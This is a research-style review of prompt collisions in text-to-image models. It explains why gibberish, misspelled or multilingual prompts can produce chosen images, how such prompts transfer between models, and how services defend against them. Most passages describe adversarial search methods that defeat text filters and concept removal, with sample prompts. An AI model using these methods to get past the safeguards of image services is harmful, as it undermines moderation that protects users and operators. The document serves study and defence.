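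Seven of the 200 words scored 100%. Fraser rejected four because they had an obvious source. For example, "skogum" contains the Swedish word for forest. The other three were "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced cartoon characters. But he rejected "crashor" because it contains "crash" and "groomus" because it contains "groom", and the same reasoning would rule out "crashax" and "broomix", leaving "snudgeoid" as the only convincing example of an invented word that reliably produces one kind of picture.

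### A different model

In the best-known transfer result for prompts of this kind, Liu and colleagues report that ten out of ten prompts found on LAION's open replica of DALL·E 2 also worked on DALL·E 2 itself. They don't state how many prompts they tried on DALL·E 2 to get these ten, so the result doesn't give a transfer rate. Transfer should also be fairly easy in this case, because LAION built the replica to follow DALL·E 2's design. Liu and colleagues ran separate searches for DALL·E mini and Imagen, and report no test of one model's prompts on the other.

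*CAHS-Attack* calls its method transferable, but all its experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its prompts may well work on other models with the same CLIP text encoder, because the search uses only that encoder.

*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tests transfer, but for prompts meant to improve images. It adapts users' prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tests them on four other models. The adapted prompts scored higher than those from rival methods on all four, with an especially large lead on Stable Diffusion 3. This suggests that useful wording can carry over to a much newer model, but the score rated the images and didn't measure whether each prompt still produced the same picture.

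Prompts sometimes transfer between models even when they are meant to work on only one. Huang and colleagues tested a rival method, TVN, which adds an ending to a prompt so that one particular model produces the wrong image. The endings for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also disrupted 2.1, so TVN misidentified one model as the other. A search on one model can therefore find weaknesses that another model shares, even though collapsed prompts didn't transfer between the same two models.

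Fluent prompts can fail to transfer too, because models add different details to the same text. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, developed CompCon, an evolutionary search for visual features that one model adds and another doesn't. It works as follows:

1. Generate images from the same prompts with both models.
2. Have a vision-language model list features that are more common in one model's images.
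3. For each feature, have a language model describe what the prompts that trigger it have in common.
4. Write 25 new prompts that fit this description but don't directly relate to the feature, and generate three images per prompt with each model.
5. Count a prompt as a success if most of its images show the difference. Use the results to improve the description, and repeat from step 3.

CompCon found that PixArt tends to draw wet streets when a prompt describes sadness or loneliness in a city, and flames when it describes anger. SDXL-Lightning doesn't do this when given the same prompts. These are selected findings, but the method was reasonably accurate on a test with 60 known differences. Its best description of the triggering prompts scored an average of 0.64, where 0.5 means a partial match and 1 a full match.

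Step 4 resembles a collision search because the prompts must produce a feature without mentioning it. For a target picture of a wet street at night, a search on PixArt might find a readable sentence about loneliness that mentions neither rain nor water. On SDXL-Lightning, the same sentence would probably produce a dry street. A collision that relies on a detail the model adds by itself is therefore less likely to transfer than one whose words describe the picture indirectly.

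A prompt can also fail on another model because it is too long. Buchnick and colleagues limit their prompts to 77 tokens because models with a CLIP text encoder may cut off anything longer. A longer prompt found on a model without this limit could lose its last few details on a model that has it.

### A later version of the same product

The version number is a poor guide to whether a prompt will still work after an update. Simonen and colleagues got very similar default images from Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 with the same prompts. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract images with some of the same motifs. In the larger collection, the major versions generally had different default images, although versions 3 and 4 shared some motifs.

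A prompt is probably more likely to keep working if the new model was developed from the old one's weights. The collapsed prompts that Huang and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 1.4 still gave consistent images on 1.5 and on Deliberate and Realistic Vision, two other models derived from it. They even worked after the researchers removed the smallest 30% of the weights in the image generator. But they didn't work on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained separately.

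Memorised prompts may be unusually durable, so an ordinary collision could break after a smaller change. Users of a commercial service often can't tell whether an update is a small adjustment or a new model, so they should date each test and repeat it after an update.

### Newer text encoders

Maus and colleagues found their four-token prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes text with CLIP alone. Many newer models use other text encoders, either instead of CLIP or alongside it. *Follow the Flow* (2025) reports that the main encoder in the FLUX models it tested is T5, which was trained only on text, and that SANA uses the language model Gemma. FLUX.2 Klein uses the language model Qwen3, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders.

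Gibberish prompts should be much less likely to work on a model that doesn't use CLIP as its text encoder. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes CLIP's encoders as good at linking words with visual attributes but worse than older language models such as BERT at understanding language. A search on a CLIP-based model can exploit links between odd word fragments and visual attributes. There is little reason to expect T5 or Qwen3 to have the same links, and they may also split the text into different tokens. Fraser did not test his nonsense words on models that use these encoders.

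For fluent prompts, the best evidence comes from Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026). In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, they tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein by removing the context from each word's embedding. If "red" was the second word, for example, they used the average of its embeddings from many unrelated sentences with "red" in the same position. Each embedding then contained information about the word and its position, but not about the rest of the prompt. The images were about as good as those from the full embeddings and matched the prompts about as well.

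These models therefore seem to rely mostly on the meanings and order of individual words. A fluent prompt such as "a timepiece high on a stone spire" should transfer well, because its words mean much the same in any good encoder. PromptEvolver's evolutionary search also found effective fluent prompts for FLUX.2 Klein, which has a language-model encoder, but the search did not enforce a minimum text distance.

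Misspelled prompts are less certain to work on another model. Spingarn and colleagues left out test prompts with misspellings and rare words because the three models often failed on them even with the full embeddings. *Follow the Flow* also left them out. T5 splits about 32% of the words in Microsoft COCO captions into pieces, so splitting isn't a problem in itself. But the encoder has to combine the pieces into the right word, which is harder if the word is misspelled. Many of the prompts that Liu and colleagues found contain misspellings and rare words, so they may do worse on newer models.

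### Prompt rewriting

On a service that rewrites prompts, the image generator never receives the original text. The table gives the predicted rather than measured effects of a newer encoder and of a rewriter on different kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Newer encoder, no rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled: "a hoesse is standing on gra ss" | May fail | Probably becomes a horse on grass, so the image survives |
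| Rare but accurate word: "a chinkapin is on the fiel d" | May fail | Probably becomes a plain description of the tree |
| Wrong word that worked on one model: "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r" | May show cassava roots | Probably asks for cassava roots, so the clock disappears |
| Unconnected tokens: "Louisiana argonhilton deta" | Probably fails | Probably becomes a scene in Louisiana, so the lizard disappears |
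| Fluent and indirect: "a timepiece high on a stone spire" | Should work | Should work, perhaps in plainer words |

Rewriting a prompt should help if a reader could work out what the prompt means, but it should break prompts that depend on one model's quirks. Simonen and colleagues similarly suggest that prompt rewriting in some commercial systems already makes default images harder to notice.

If a collision survives because the rewriter turned the submitted prompt into a plain description, the text the generator received is no longer far from the target prompt. The collision then holds for the service as a whole, but not for the image generator. When the service returns the revised prompt, a searcher should therefore measure its distance from the target prompt as well.

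Huang and colleagues had GPT rewrite their collapsed prompts before Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the images. The images were still far more consistent than those from ordinary prompts, so changing the words doesn't always remove a memorised response. The test has limited relevance to other collisions because the prompts were readable text linked to training images, and because the researchers compared the new images with each other, not with the images from the original prompts.

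A rewriter may also produce different text each time it receives the same prompt, which adds randomness beyond that of the seed. Repeated tests on such a service should start from the original prompt every time, so that the results reflect variation from both the rewriter and the seed.

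## Why can unlike prompts give similar images?

Whether a prompt will work on another model depends partly on why it worked on the first one. A strange prompt may contain pieces of words for the pictured object, or words that weren't in the model's training data. It may contain words that often appear with the object in captions, or words that produce the object only in combination. The text encoder may give nearly the same vectors to two texts that people find very different. One prompt can involve several of these causes, but they lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested some of those predictions.

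### Word pieces

DALL·E 2 often wrote gibberish when asked for a picture with writing in it. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used this gibberish as prompts. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and copied the words from the picture. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the bird phrase and the bug phrase with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

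Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL·E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. They also reported that reliable examples were hard to find and that some gibberish prompts produced random images.

In informal tests on the website AI Weirdness, "wltlttf", a string from an early neural network that made up names for paint colours, also produced sharp pictures of recognisable things, including pine cones, sushi and baby birds. An image generator learns to make a realistic picture from whatever vectors it receives, so a clear picture doesn't show that the prompt means anything. To show that, the pictures would also have to agree with each other, and the ones for "wltlttf" didn't.

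Some of the gibberish from DALL·E 2's own pictures did better in the same tests. "Te at Ecnge", from a picture of a message in tea leaves, produced tea plants, cups of tea and one stork. But "Callmas", the label on a pigeon in a list of mammals, produced snails, pine cones and a walnut. The tester still guessed that the gibberish is not random.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offered a simpler explanation than a hidden vocabulary. CLIP's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its first pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families of birds. The model may have learned from captions to link those pieces with birds.

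If so, it should be possible to build such words on purpose. Millière took the words for "birds" in Italian, French, German and Spanish (uccelli, oiseaux, Vögel and pájaros) and joined parts of them into "uccoisegeljaros", which made DALL·E 2 draw birds. "Insekafetti" produced bugs and "farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies. The words didn't have to be split where the tokenizer splits them. "Voiscellpajaraux" divides the bird words in other places and worked just as well, so the link doesn't depend on one exact set of tokens.

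He also made up words that look as if they belong to a certain family, even if they contain no meaningful part of a real word. "Woldenbüchel" produced German or Austrian villages, and "Valtorigiano" produced old Italian towns. Imitation Latin species names produced living things. These words give only a broad category, which is rarely enough to reproduce a chosen picture, but adding parts of English words can narrow the category. For example, "Watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals.

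The same made-up word can produce different images in different models. DALL·E mini, which has a different tokenizer and different training data, drew mushrooms for "farpapmaripterling" and houses for "voiscellpajaraux". Millière suggests that the model may have responded to the French look of the second word, since the houses looked French too.

Liu and colleagues later compared these methods with their own genetic search, using the same caption-ranking test. The table shows for how many of ten prompts the target caption ranked first among 100.

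| Kind of prompt | DALL·E mini | DALL·E 2 | Imagen (public reimplementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish copied from generated pictures | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Parts of words from several languages | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Invented words that resemble a word family | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Random images would succeed about once in 100 attempts, so even the copied gibberish did better than chance. Ten prompts are too few for precise rates, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. But the order is the same for all three models, and the totals are 9, 23 and 17 successes in 30 attempts. The prompts with the most recognisable word parts worked best, as the word-piece explanation predicts.

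The results for Imagen suggest that the effect isn't limited to CLIP, because Imagen's text encoder was trained only on text. An encoder trained on several languages can link "insek" with insects without using any images.

Prompts built from word pieces look unlike the target prompt mainly to readers who don't recognise the pieces. Someone who knows German, French and Italian has a fair chance of guessing what "insekafetti" means. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the multilingual prompts also had the highest measured text similarity to the target prompts, between 0.39 and 0.46, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the other two kinds.

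### Unknown words

The three older models in the same study, AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, have a fixed dictionary of whole words. Neither "paking" nor "parnikg" is in it, so both become the same unknown token and, with the same seed, must produce the same picture.

This kind of collision is perfect, but we learn little from it because the texts become identical before the model processes them. Its effect is also narrow because the unknown token contains no information about any particular object. A misspelling can remove a cow from the prompt but cannot add a boat, so the remaining words determine what the model draws.

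Made-up words should therefore fail on the older models, and Liu and colleagues report that none of the earlier methods worked on those models. They attribute this to the models' small, single-language training sets. The fixed dictionary would have had the same effect, because "uccoisegeljaros" would become an unknown token, like any other string not in the dictionary.

Current tokenizers can split almost any string into known pieces, so this explanation no longer applies literally. The nearest modern equivalent may be the default images that Simonen and colleagues found Midjourney produces for unrelated prompts containing unfamiliar terms. The encoder receives the pieces of these terms, but perhaps the model has learned too little about them for them to affect the image much.

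### Association

A model can also draw an object that the prompt never names if the prompt's other words usually accompany that object. This probably explains why "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r" produces a clock. Captions that mention something on the side of a tower often refer to a clock, so the rest of the prompt may be enough to produce one.

The best evidence for this is in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, by Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2024). They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "a fish swimming in an aquarium" and "a turtle swimming in an aquarium". For each pair, they searched for five tokens that would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the object from one prompt when added to the end of the other. They repeated each search ten times, generated five images per result, and counted a result as a success if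 most of its images matched the other prompt.

The success rate was often very different in the two directions:

| Original object | Object to draw instead | Success rate | Success rate in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in an aquarium | Turtle | 90% | 0% |
| Horse in a lake | Swan | 90% | 0% |
| Human dancing in the rain | Robot | 60% | 0% |
| Man reading in a library | Woman | 70% | 50% |

For the change from turtle to fish, the paper gives 1.5% in one place and 0% in another. Some pairs failed in both directions. For example, no added text turned a dragon next to a treasure chest into a knight, or the knight into a dragon.

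Shahgir and colleagues found that what the model draws when the noun is blank predicted a search's success better than how natural the two prompts were. They replaced the noun with an empty token and measured which prompt was closer to the result in CLIP's text encoder. Searches succeeded 40% of the time on average when the target was closer, and 12% otherwise. The difference in perplexity between the two prompts had almost no correlation with success (0.05), although the researchers had expected the more natural sentence to be the easier target.

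Human intuition about what a prompt will produce can be wrong. Most people would fill in "a ___ swimming in an aquarium" with a fish, but Stable Diffusion is strongly biased towards a turtle. The words "swimming in an aquarium" therefore help the search when the target is a turtle and hinder it when the target is a fish.

It also mattered whether the model could draw the target reliably from a plain prompt. When it could, and the target was also the one closer to the blank sentence, the average success rate was 60%. When neither was true, it was 5%. In a larger set of 1,000 automatically generated pairs, the rates were 35% and 9%. Distance from the blank sentence accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success (a correlation of −0.39).

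Not all of these prompts are strictly collisions. The search used gradients and set no minimum text distance, so the added tokens often include the target's name or a synonym, such as "tortoise" for the turtle. Other prompts are closer to pure association. To replace a birdhouse on a branch with a jack-o'-lantern, one search added "sectional grizzly pumpkin micro costume", where "pumpkin" and "costume" together probably suggested Halloween.

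The link that Dunlap and colleagues found in PixArt between lonely city scenes and wet streets is a cleaner example, because the prompts don't mention rain. Both results suggest choosing the starting sentence for a collision search with care, since a sentence whose blank version already tends towards the target should need fewer changes.

### Combination

In the examples that Maus and colleagues checked, the target object appeared only when several tokens were combined. Each token might contribute a weak hint, or two tokens might form a recognisable word or phrase. Some tokens might also suppress an object that would otherwise appear.

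Shahgir and colleagues found five tokens that turned a red panda in a forest into a car, then removed tokens to see how many were necessary. Two tokens, "chained porsche", were enough, and "porsche" is a make of car. To turn a guitar in a music shop into a piano, the search added "serendipity upright three bank piano", and all five tokens were necessary. The word "piano" was not enough by itself, so the other tokens must have helped to remove the guitar or strengthen the piano.

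Unlike prompts may give similar images partly because text-to-image models don't limit each word to one role, as human readers normally do. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) shows that DALL·E 2 can draw both meanings of an ambiguous noun in one picture. It can also draw a word as an object and use the same word to change the properties of a different object. If a model gives words several roles, a list of unrelated words can produce a scene that no reader would get from it.

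A single addition can even override the rest of the prompt. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a method that searches for such an addition among vectors instead of words. In one example, adding a single token embedding to "a photo of a cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a car, whereas adding the word "car" usually gives a picture of both.

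The altered prompt and "a photo of a car" both produce a car, but in CLIP's text encoder the altered prompt is closer to "a photo of a cat" (similarity 0.742) than to "a photo of a car" (0.546). Some of the vectors worked with many different prompts and always produced the same object.

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues infer from the small change in the CLIP score that the weakness lies in the image generator. That may be right, but the score compares one summary vector per prompt, while the generator receives a vector for every token. An unusual vector for one token could change the image a lot without changing the summary vector much. The result still shows that two prompts can be close in a CLIP comparison and produce completely different images.

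Such vectors are easy to find with gradients. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, human judges confirmed that 87.5% of the searches found a vector that made the named object disappear from most images. The rate was 84.2% for DeepFloyd, whose text encoder is T5, so a different encoder does not solve the problem. Random vectors never worked. The vectors don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type them into a commercial service. They show what the generator would do with the right input, which a searcher with black-box access may not be able to supply.

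### Unreadable prompts for language models

The most detailed studies of how the tokens in a strange prompt work together concern language models. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) had a model generate 100 answers to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They call the result an evil twin because it works like the original prompt but looks unintelligible.

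They measured how well it does that job with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = average of [log P(answer | original) − log P(answer | twin)]

The average is over answers the model generates from the original prompt. P is the probability the model assigns to an answer given a prompt. The divergence is 0 only if every answer has the same probability under both prompts.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. With natural logarithms, this means a typical answer was about 40 times less probable after this prompt than after the original. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the answers, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This guess is much easier to read, but its divergence was 19.4, which makes a typical answer about 270 million times less probable than after the original.

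This twin is partly readable, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's fluent guess leaves out the number, which matters if every answer lists two methods. The twin therefore keeps more of the original's content than GPT-4's guess does. Like Millière's multilingual words, it conveys meaning by mixing languages.

Besides such keywords, the odd tokens in the twins also affect the model's answers. To test whether the model ignores them, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word. On average, this changed the answers more for the twins than for the ordinary prompts.

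A follow-up study gives a more detailed picture. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked for ten-token prompts that made a language model produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. They did this for six models, and report the main results for one of them, Pythia-6.9B, with 208 prompts. They then removed and replaced tokens to see what each one did, and found four kinds:

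- The last token was almost never removable. It usually fits the start of the continuation, as one word fits the next in ordinary text.
- About a fifth of the tokens had no effect, and the model gave the same continuation without them. The search has to fill ten places even if it needs only eight.
- Keywords have a loose connection with the continuation. They could be replaced only by a few related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
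- Fillers have to be there, but many unrelated tokens can take their place.

One of these prompts contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among a jumble of symbols and ends with "they". The model continues with "attack the body's own tissues". A reader who sees the continuation can easily tell which parts of the prompt produced it, even though the prompt isn't a sentence.

The two studies' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether the odd tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token they couldn't remove, and on average about 303 left the continuation unchanged. A given substitute therefore left it unchanged only about 3% of the time, so it isn't surprising that the single substitute Melamed and colleagues used nearly always had some effect.

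The order of the tokens also mattered, so the prompts are more than sets of keywords. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the continuation almost completely, even when the last token stayed in place. One likely reason is that shuffling breaks up words that consist of several tokens.

Ordinary text behaved in much the same way. The original passages averaged 39 tokens, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove about 24 of them without changing the model's continuation. Many of the shortened passages no longer looked like sentences. This suggests that unreadable prompts work through a language model's normal processing of text rather than through a hidden language.

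Some of this should carry over to text-to-image models. A search for a fixed number of tokens will probably return some that do nothing, whatever the model generates. For example, the car needed only two of the five added tokens. Loosely related keywords should also matter, since they are another form of association.

The importance of the last token is less likely to carry over to image generators. The last token has a special role in a language model because the model continues the text from there, whereas an image generator receives vectors for the whole prompt at every step. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion also gives the end of a prompt extra weight, but the cause may be different.

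Both studies also used gradients to find their prompts, and the follow-up required an exact match. A collision search accepts any similar image, so its prompts may have more replaceable tokens. A researcher with black-box access could check this by removing and replacing tokens in the same way and generating several images each time.

### Differences that the encoder ignores

In the examples so far, the strange prompt has contained something that points to the target, however indirectly. The encoder may also fail to distinguish two texts. Song and colleagues reversed the usual adversarial example by searching for unrelated texts that a model would judge to be equivalent.

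They attacked models for four tasks, including recognising paraphrases and choosing the best reply in a conversation. The search used the model's gradients to choose the words. To keep the texts unrelated, it banned the main words of the original sentence and between 500 and 2,000 other words that were most similar to it by the model's measure.

On a standard set of paraphrases from Microsoft, the model classified 97.8% of the nonsense texts as paraphrases and gave them an average score of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for real paraphrases. BERTScore, a separate measure of similarity in meaning, averaged −0.22 for the nonsense texts and 0.66 for the real paraphrases. The nonsense texts were therefore not even loose paraphrases, and the model was wrong to score them so highly.

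Even with thousands of words banned, some collisions still contain words associated with the original. One conversation included the sentence "i went to school to be a vet, but i didn't like it". The model ranked a garbled text about not having been "an animal, or a human or a soldier" as the top reply. A vet can be an animal doctor or an ex-soldier, and the text includes words related to both meanings.

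The collisions were also specific to the model. When Song and colleagues retrained the same kind of model with another random seed, 64.5% of the nonsense texts still worked. None worked on RoBERTa, a related model with different pretraining, as there is no reason for one encoder's errors to appear in another. By contrast, when Melamed and colleagues tried 100 evil twins found on the small model Vicuna on GPT-4, 62 got the highest rating. The twins often keep words from the original prompt, and those words have the same meaning in any good model.

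Song and colleagues compare their collisions with earlier findings that image classifiers can give pictures of different things identical representations. Researchers call this excessive invariance. A classifier has to ignore some differences, such as the lighting in a photograph of a dog, but it may also learn to ignore differences that matter.

Daras and Dimakis similarly conjectured that DALL·E 2's CLIP text encoder places "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird", but they couldn't check this because they had access only to the finished images.

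There is some evidence that text-to-image models ignore differences between ordinary sentences. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, "a photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but when Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of the images had no cat. A prompt that mentions a cat can therefore give much the same picture as one that doesn't. The researchers found fewer errors of several kinds with DeepFloyd, and concluded that some failures come from the text encoder and others from the image generator.

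Spingarn and colleagues tested three recent models with newer encoders, and the models seem to make little use of the context that the encoder adds to each word's embedding. Two prompts that differ only in how their words relate might therefore produce the same picture even if the encoder represents the difference well.

In some models even unrelated words have very similar encodings, so a high similarity between two encodings does not by itself show that the encoder has confused the texts. The image generator was trained with those encodings and can respond to small differences between them. To test whether the encoder causes a collision, one has to compare the similarity of the two prompts' encodings with that of unrelated prompts in the same model.

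### Finding the cause of a particular collision

A searcher who has found a strange prompt can test several explanations by changing the prompt and generating new images. The table lists one test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | Respell the odd word to remove the familiar pieces | The object disappears |
| Unknown words | Replace the odd word with other meaningless strings | The picture stays much the same |
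| Association | Leave the odd word out or blank | The object still appears |
| Combination | Try each token, pair and triple separately | The object appears only with several tokens |
| Encoder ignores the difference | Compare the encodings of both prompts with those of unrelated prompts | The two encodings are unusually close |

All but the last test need only black-box access, and most need few images. Testing ten variants with five images each would take only 50. For the "cassavas" prompt, besides using the blank-word baseline, the searcher could replace the word with a meaningless string, and then with "bicycle". If the clock disappears only for "bicycle", the model probably treats "cassavas" as an unknown word and draws what usually hangs on a tower.

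The tests can overlap. A blank and a meaningless string may have the same effect, and removing a word changes the position of all the words after it.

### What a collision proves

A reliable collision proves that the mapping from text to pictures is many-to-one at that point, because two texts that are far apart by the chosen text measure produce pictures that are close by the image measure. The collision also shows that the text measure and the text-to-image model respond to different things, as they did for the misspelled prompts.

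Collisions are to be expected, because CLIP's vocabulary allows about 8 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens. Even if people could tell apart 10²⁴ different pictures, which is surely generous, each picture would have an average of 8 × 10²² prompts, most of which would not be sensible descriptions of anything. A search shows that some collisions can be found with a limited number of queries.

Finding a collision doesn't show how common collisions are, because a search is designed to find exceptions. The success rate that Liu and colleagues report measures how well their search works, not what share of prompts collide. Estimating that share would require drawing prompts at random and checking each against the target. But even if none of 1,000 random four-token prompts collided, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, which is about 17 million billion prompts. A random sample of ordinary prompts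 from real users would show how often two people who ask for different things get the same picture, which is a more practical question.

Two prompts can produce similar images through different internal processes, so a collision does not show that the model interprets them in the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unreadable and ordinary prompts often took different paths through a language model's layers. The same could be true of an image generator.

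A better test of whether two prompts are equivalent is to change both in the same way. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" meant "bird" to DALL·E 2, it should have the same effect as "bird" in every sentence. When Daras and Dimakis asked for the phrase in different artistic styles, the model sometimes drew flying insects. In those prompts, the phrase seems to have meant something closer to "a thing that flies", which no one could have learned from the first pictures of birds.

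## What does this mean for security, and what helps?

Some image services use a text filter to block prompts that seem to request a forbidden image. Since any harm comes from the image rather than the text, the filter should either block or allow both prompts in a collision, where two very different prompts produce the same image. If it blocks only one, it is wrong about one of them.

If a service banned pictures of clocks, its prompt filter would have no reason to block "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r", although DALL·E mini draws a clock from it. Even a filter that interpreted English perfectly would miss it, because the sentence is about a root vegetable. To catch it, a filter, or a moderator reading the prompts afterwards, would have to predict what that particular model draws.

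Searches of this kind have defeated text filters.

A filter can match the model's behaviour more closely by using the generator's own text encoder. Sharing an encoder is a flaw when measuring text distance, but it helps here because texts with similar vectors in the generator will also have similar vectors in the filter. The filter would still miss collisions that arise later in generation, when different vectors lead to similar pictures. It also can't account for the seed. If a prompt gives a forbidden picture one time in twenty, there is no single correct decision about the prompt, but each picture can still be judged individually.

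### Removing a concept by name

Developers can also change the model so that it no longer draws something, but training it to stop responding to a name removes only one way to get the picture. Suppose they train a model to draw something else whenever the prompt contains "clock". The image generator may still be able to draw a clock from a prompt without that word, such as "A timepiece high on a stone spire" or a sentence made of words that usually appear near clocks in captions.

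The removal may well spread to related words, since their embeddings are similar, but testing the name alone can't show how far it spreads. A developer should test many kinds of prompt and look at the pictures. A black-box search for the removed object is a useful extra test. But if the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the removal worked, because the search can miss prompts that work, as the genetic search did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

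### Checking and rewriting the text

Liu and colleagues ran their prompts through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, and 20% of them passed. One was "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", which is odd but contains no errors. Catching the other 80% is a good result for such a simple check, but ordinary users make typing errors too, so a service can't refuse every prompt that contains one.

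A defence can correct a prompt's spelling and then filter the corrected text. "A hoesse is standing on gra ss" becomes a plain sentence about a horse, which any filter can judge. The generator must also receive the corrected version, or it will work from text that the filter hasn't judged. Correction leaves "Cassavas" unchanged because it is a real word, and it can damage unusual names, such as the mountain Baruntse. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work easily broke defences based on typo correctors.

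A perplexity check catches a different group of prompts. Under the language model GPT-2, prompts from the genetic search on DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Imagen had average perplexities between 420 and 872, while copied gibberish and invented words averaged between 4,931 and 6,815. A cut-off of 2,000 would probably stop most of the gibberish but let through most of the search prompts. A lower cut-off would catch more of the search prompts, but would also flag ordinary prompts that consist of style terms, product names or words from another language.

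False alarms matter because searches are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts come from searches, and that a check flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 prompts from searches and about 10,000 from ordinary users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged prompts will come from a search. High perplexity is therefore a reasonable ground for looking more closely at the image, but a poor one for refusing the request.

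Rewriting the prompt with a language model also corrects the spelling, and it can turn a disguised description into a plain one. The filter therefore has to read the rewritten prompt. If it reads only the original, rewriting can weaken security, because the generator then receives a clear description that the filter never checked. Rewriting requires an extra call to a language model, and it frustrates users who chose their words carefully.

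### Judging the image

A check on the finished image tests for harmful content directly, so it doesn't matter whether the prompt was misspelled, fluent or gibberish, or whether an unlucky seed produced the picture. The service has to generate each image before it can reject it, so it spends compute on images that nobody receives. The extra compute seems modest, since most requests are harmless and the service would have generated those images anyway.

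Liu and colleagues object that training an image filter may require a large collection of labelled images, and that the category of harmful images can be hard to define, as with deepfakes. A program can recognise a clock from the pixels, but the pixels may not show whether a realistic scene ever happened or whether the person in it agreed to the picture. In such cases the service needs other information, which may include the prompt.

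An image checker also makes mistakes, and people can search for them, as Zhu and colleagues did with their animal pictures. Such searches limit what a service gains by combining checks. If a text filter misses 10% of unwanted requests and an image checker misses 5%, the two together miss 0.5%, provided their errors are unrelated. That may be roughly true for ordinary users, but not for someone who runs a search against both, because the search keeps only the prompts that both checks get wrong.

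### Limiting repeated, similar queries

A search produces a recognizable pattern of queries. The first round of the genetic search consists of 300 variants of one sentence, which few ordinary users would submit. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using such patterns to protect image classifiers. Its detector, a neural network, measures how similar each new query is to earlier ones, and it easily detected the best attacks of the time.

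*Blacklight* (2020) made the comparison fast enough for millions of queries. It computes a short fingerprint from random samples of each query and counts how many parts match stored fingerprints. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences like this have cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

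Those results are for images that differ by a few pixels. *Blacklight* left language to future work, and prompts are harder because honest users also submit runs of similar text. Someone who tries "a white boat on a lake", then adds "at dusk", then changes "white" to "red" looks like an attacker searching slowly. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries one pair at a time, because they raise such false alarms and because attackers can adjust the size of their changes to stay below the threshold. Looking at the whole run should help, since 300 variants are much more suspicious than ten.

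The service also has to store its users' prompts, which reduces their privacy, and it can only detect a search from the queries it receives. A search like PromptEvolver needs few prompts, and someone who searches on a downloaded substitute, as Liu and colleagues did for DALL·E 2, sends the real service only the finished prompt. Limits on similar queries make searching on a commercial service slower and more expensive, but they can't stop a prompt found elsewhere.

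### Training the text encoder on altered text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to make CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to small changes in spelling. Their method, LEAF, repeats these steps during training:

1. Take a caption and choose 50 random positions in it.
2. Put a space at each position in turn, and find the one where this moves the embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered caption.
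3. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most damaging one.
4. Adjust the encoder so that the embedding of the altered caption moves back towards the original embedding.

The program rejects changes that create a new English word. Without this rule it turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and a model that draws a beer or a shop from those prompts is working correctly. Training used 80,000 captions and ran on a single graphics processor. Because the new encoder imitates the old one on unaltered text, developers can put it into an existing image generator without retraining the rest.

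In one test, models sorted news items into four topics after an attacker had changed one character. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.2% in models whose image encoder had also been trained against attacks. With an ordinary image encoder, it rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy at recognising photographs fell from 76.4% to 73.4%.

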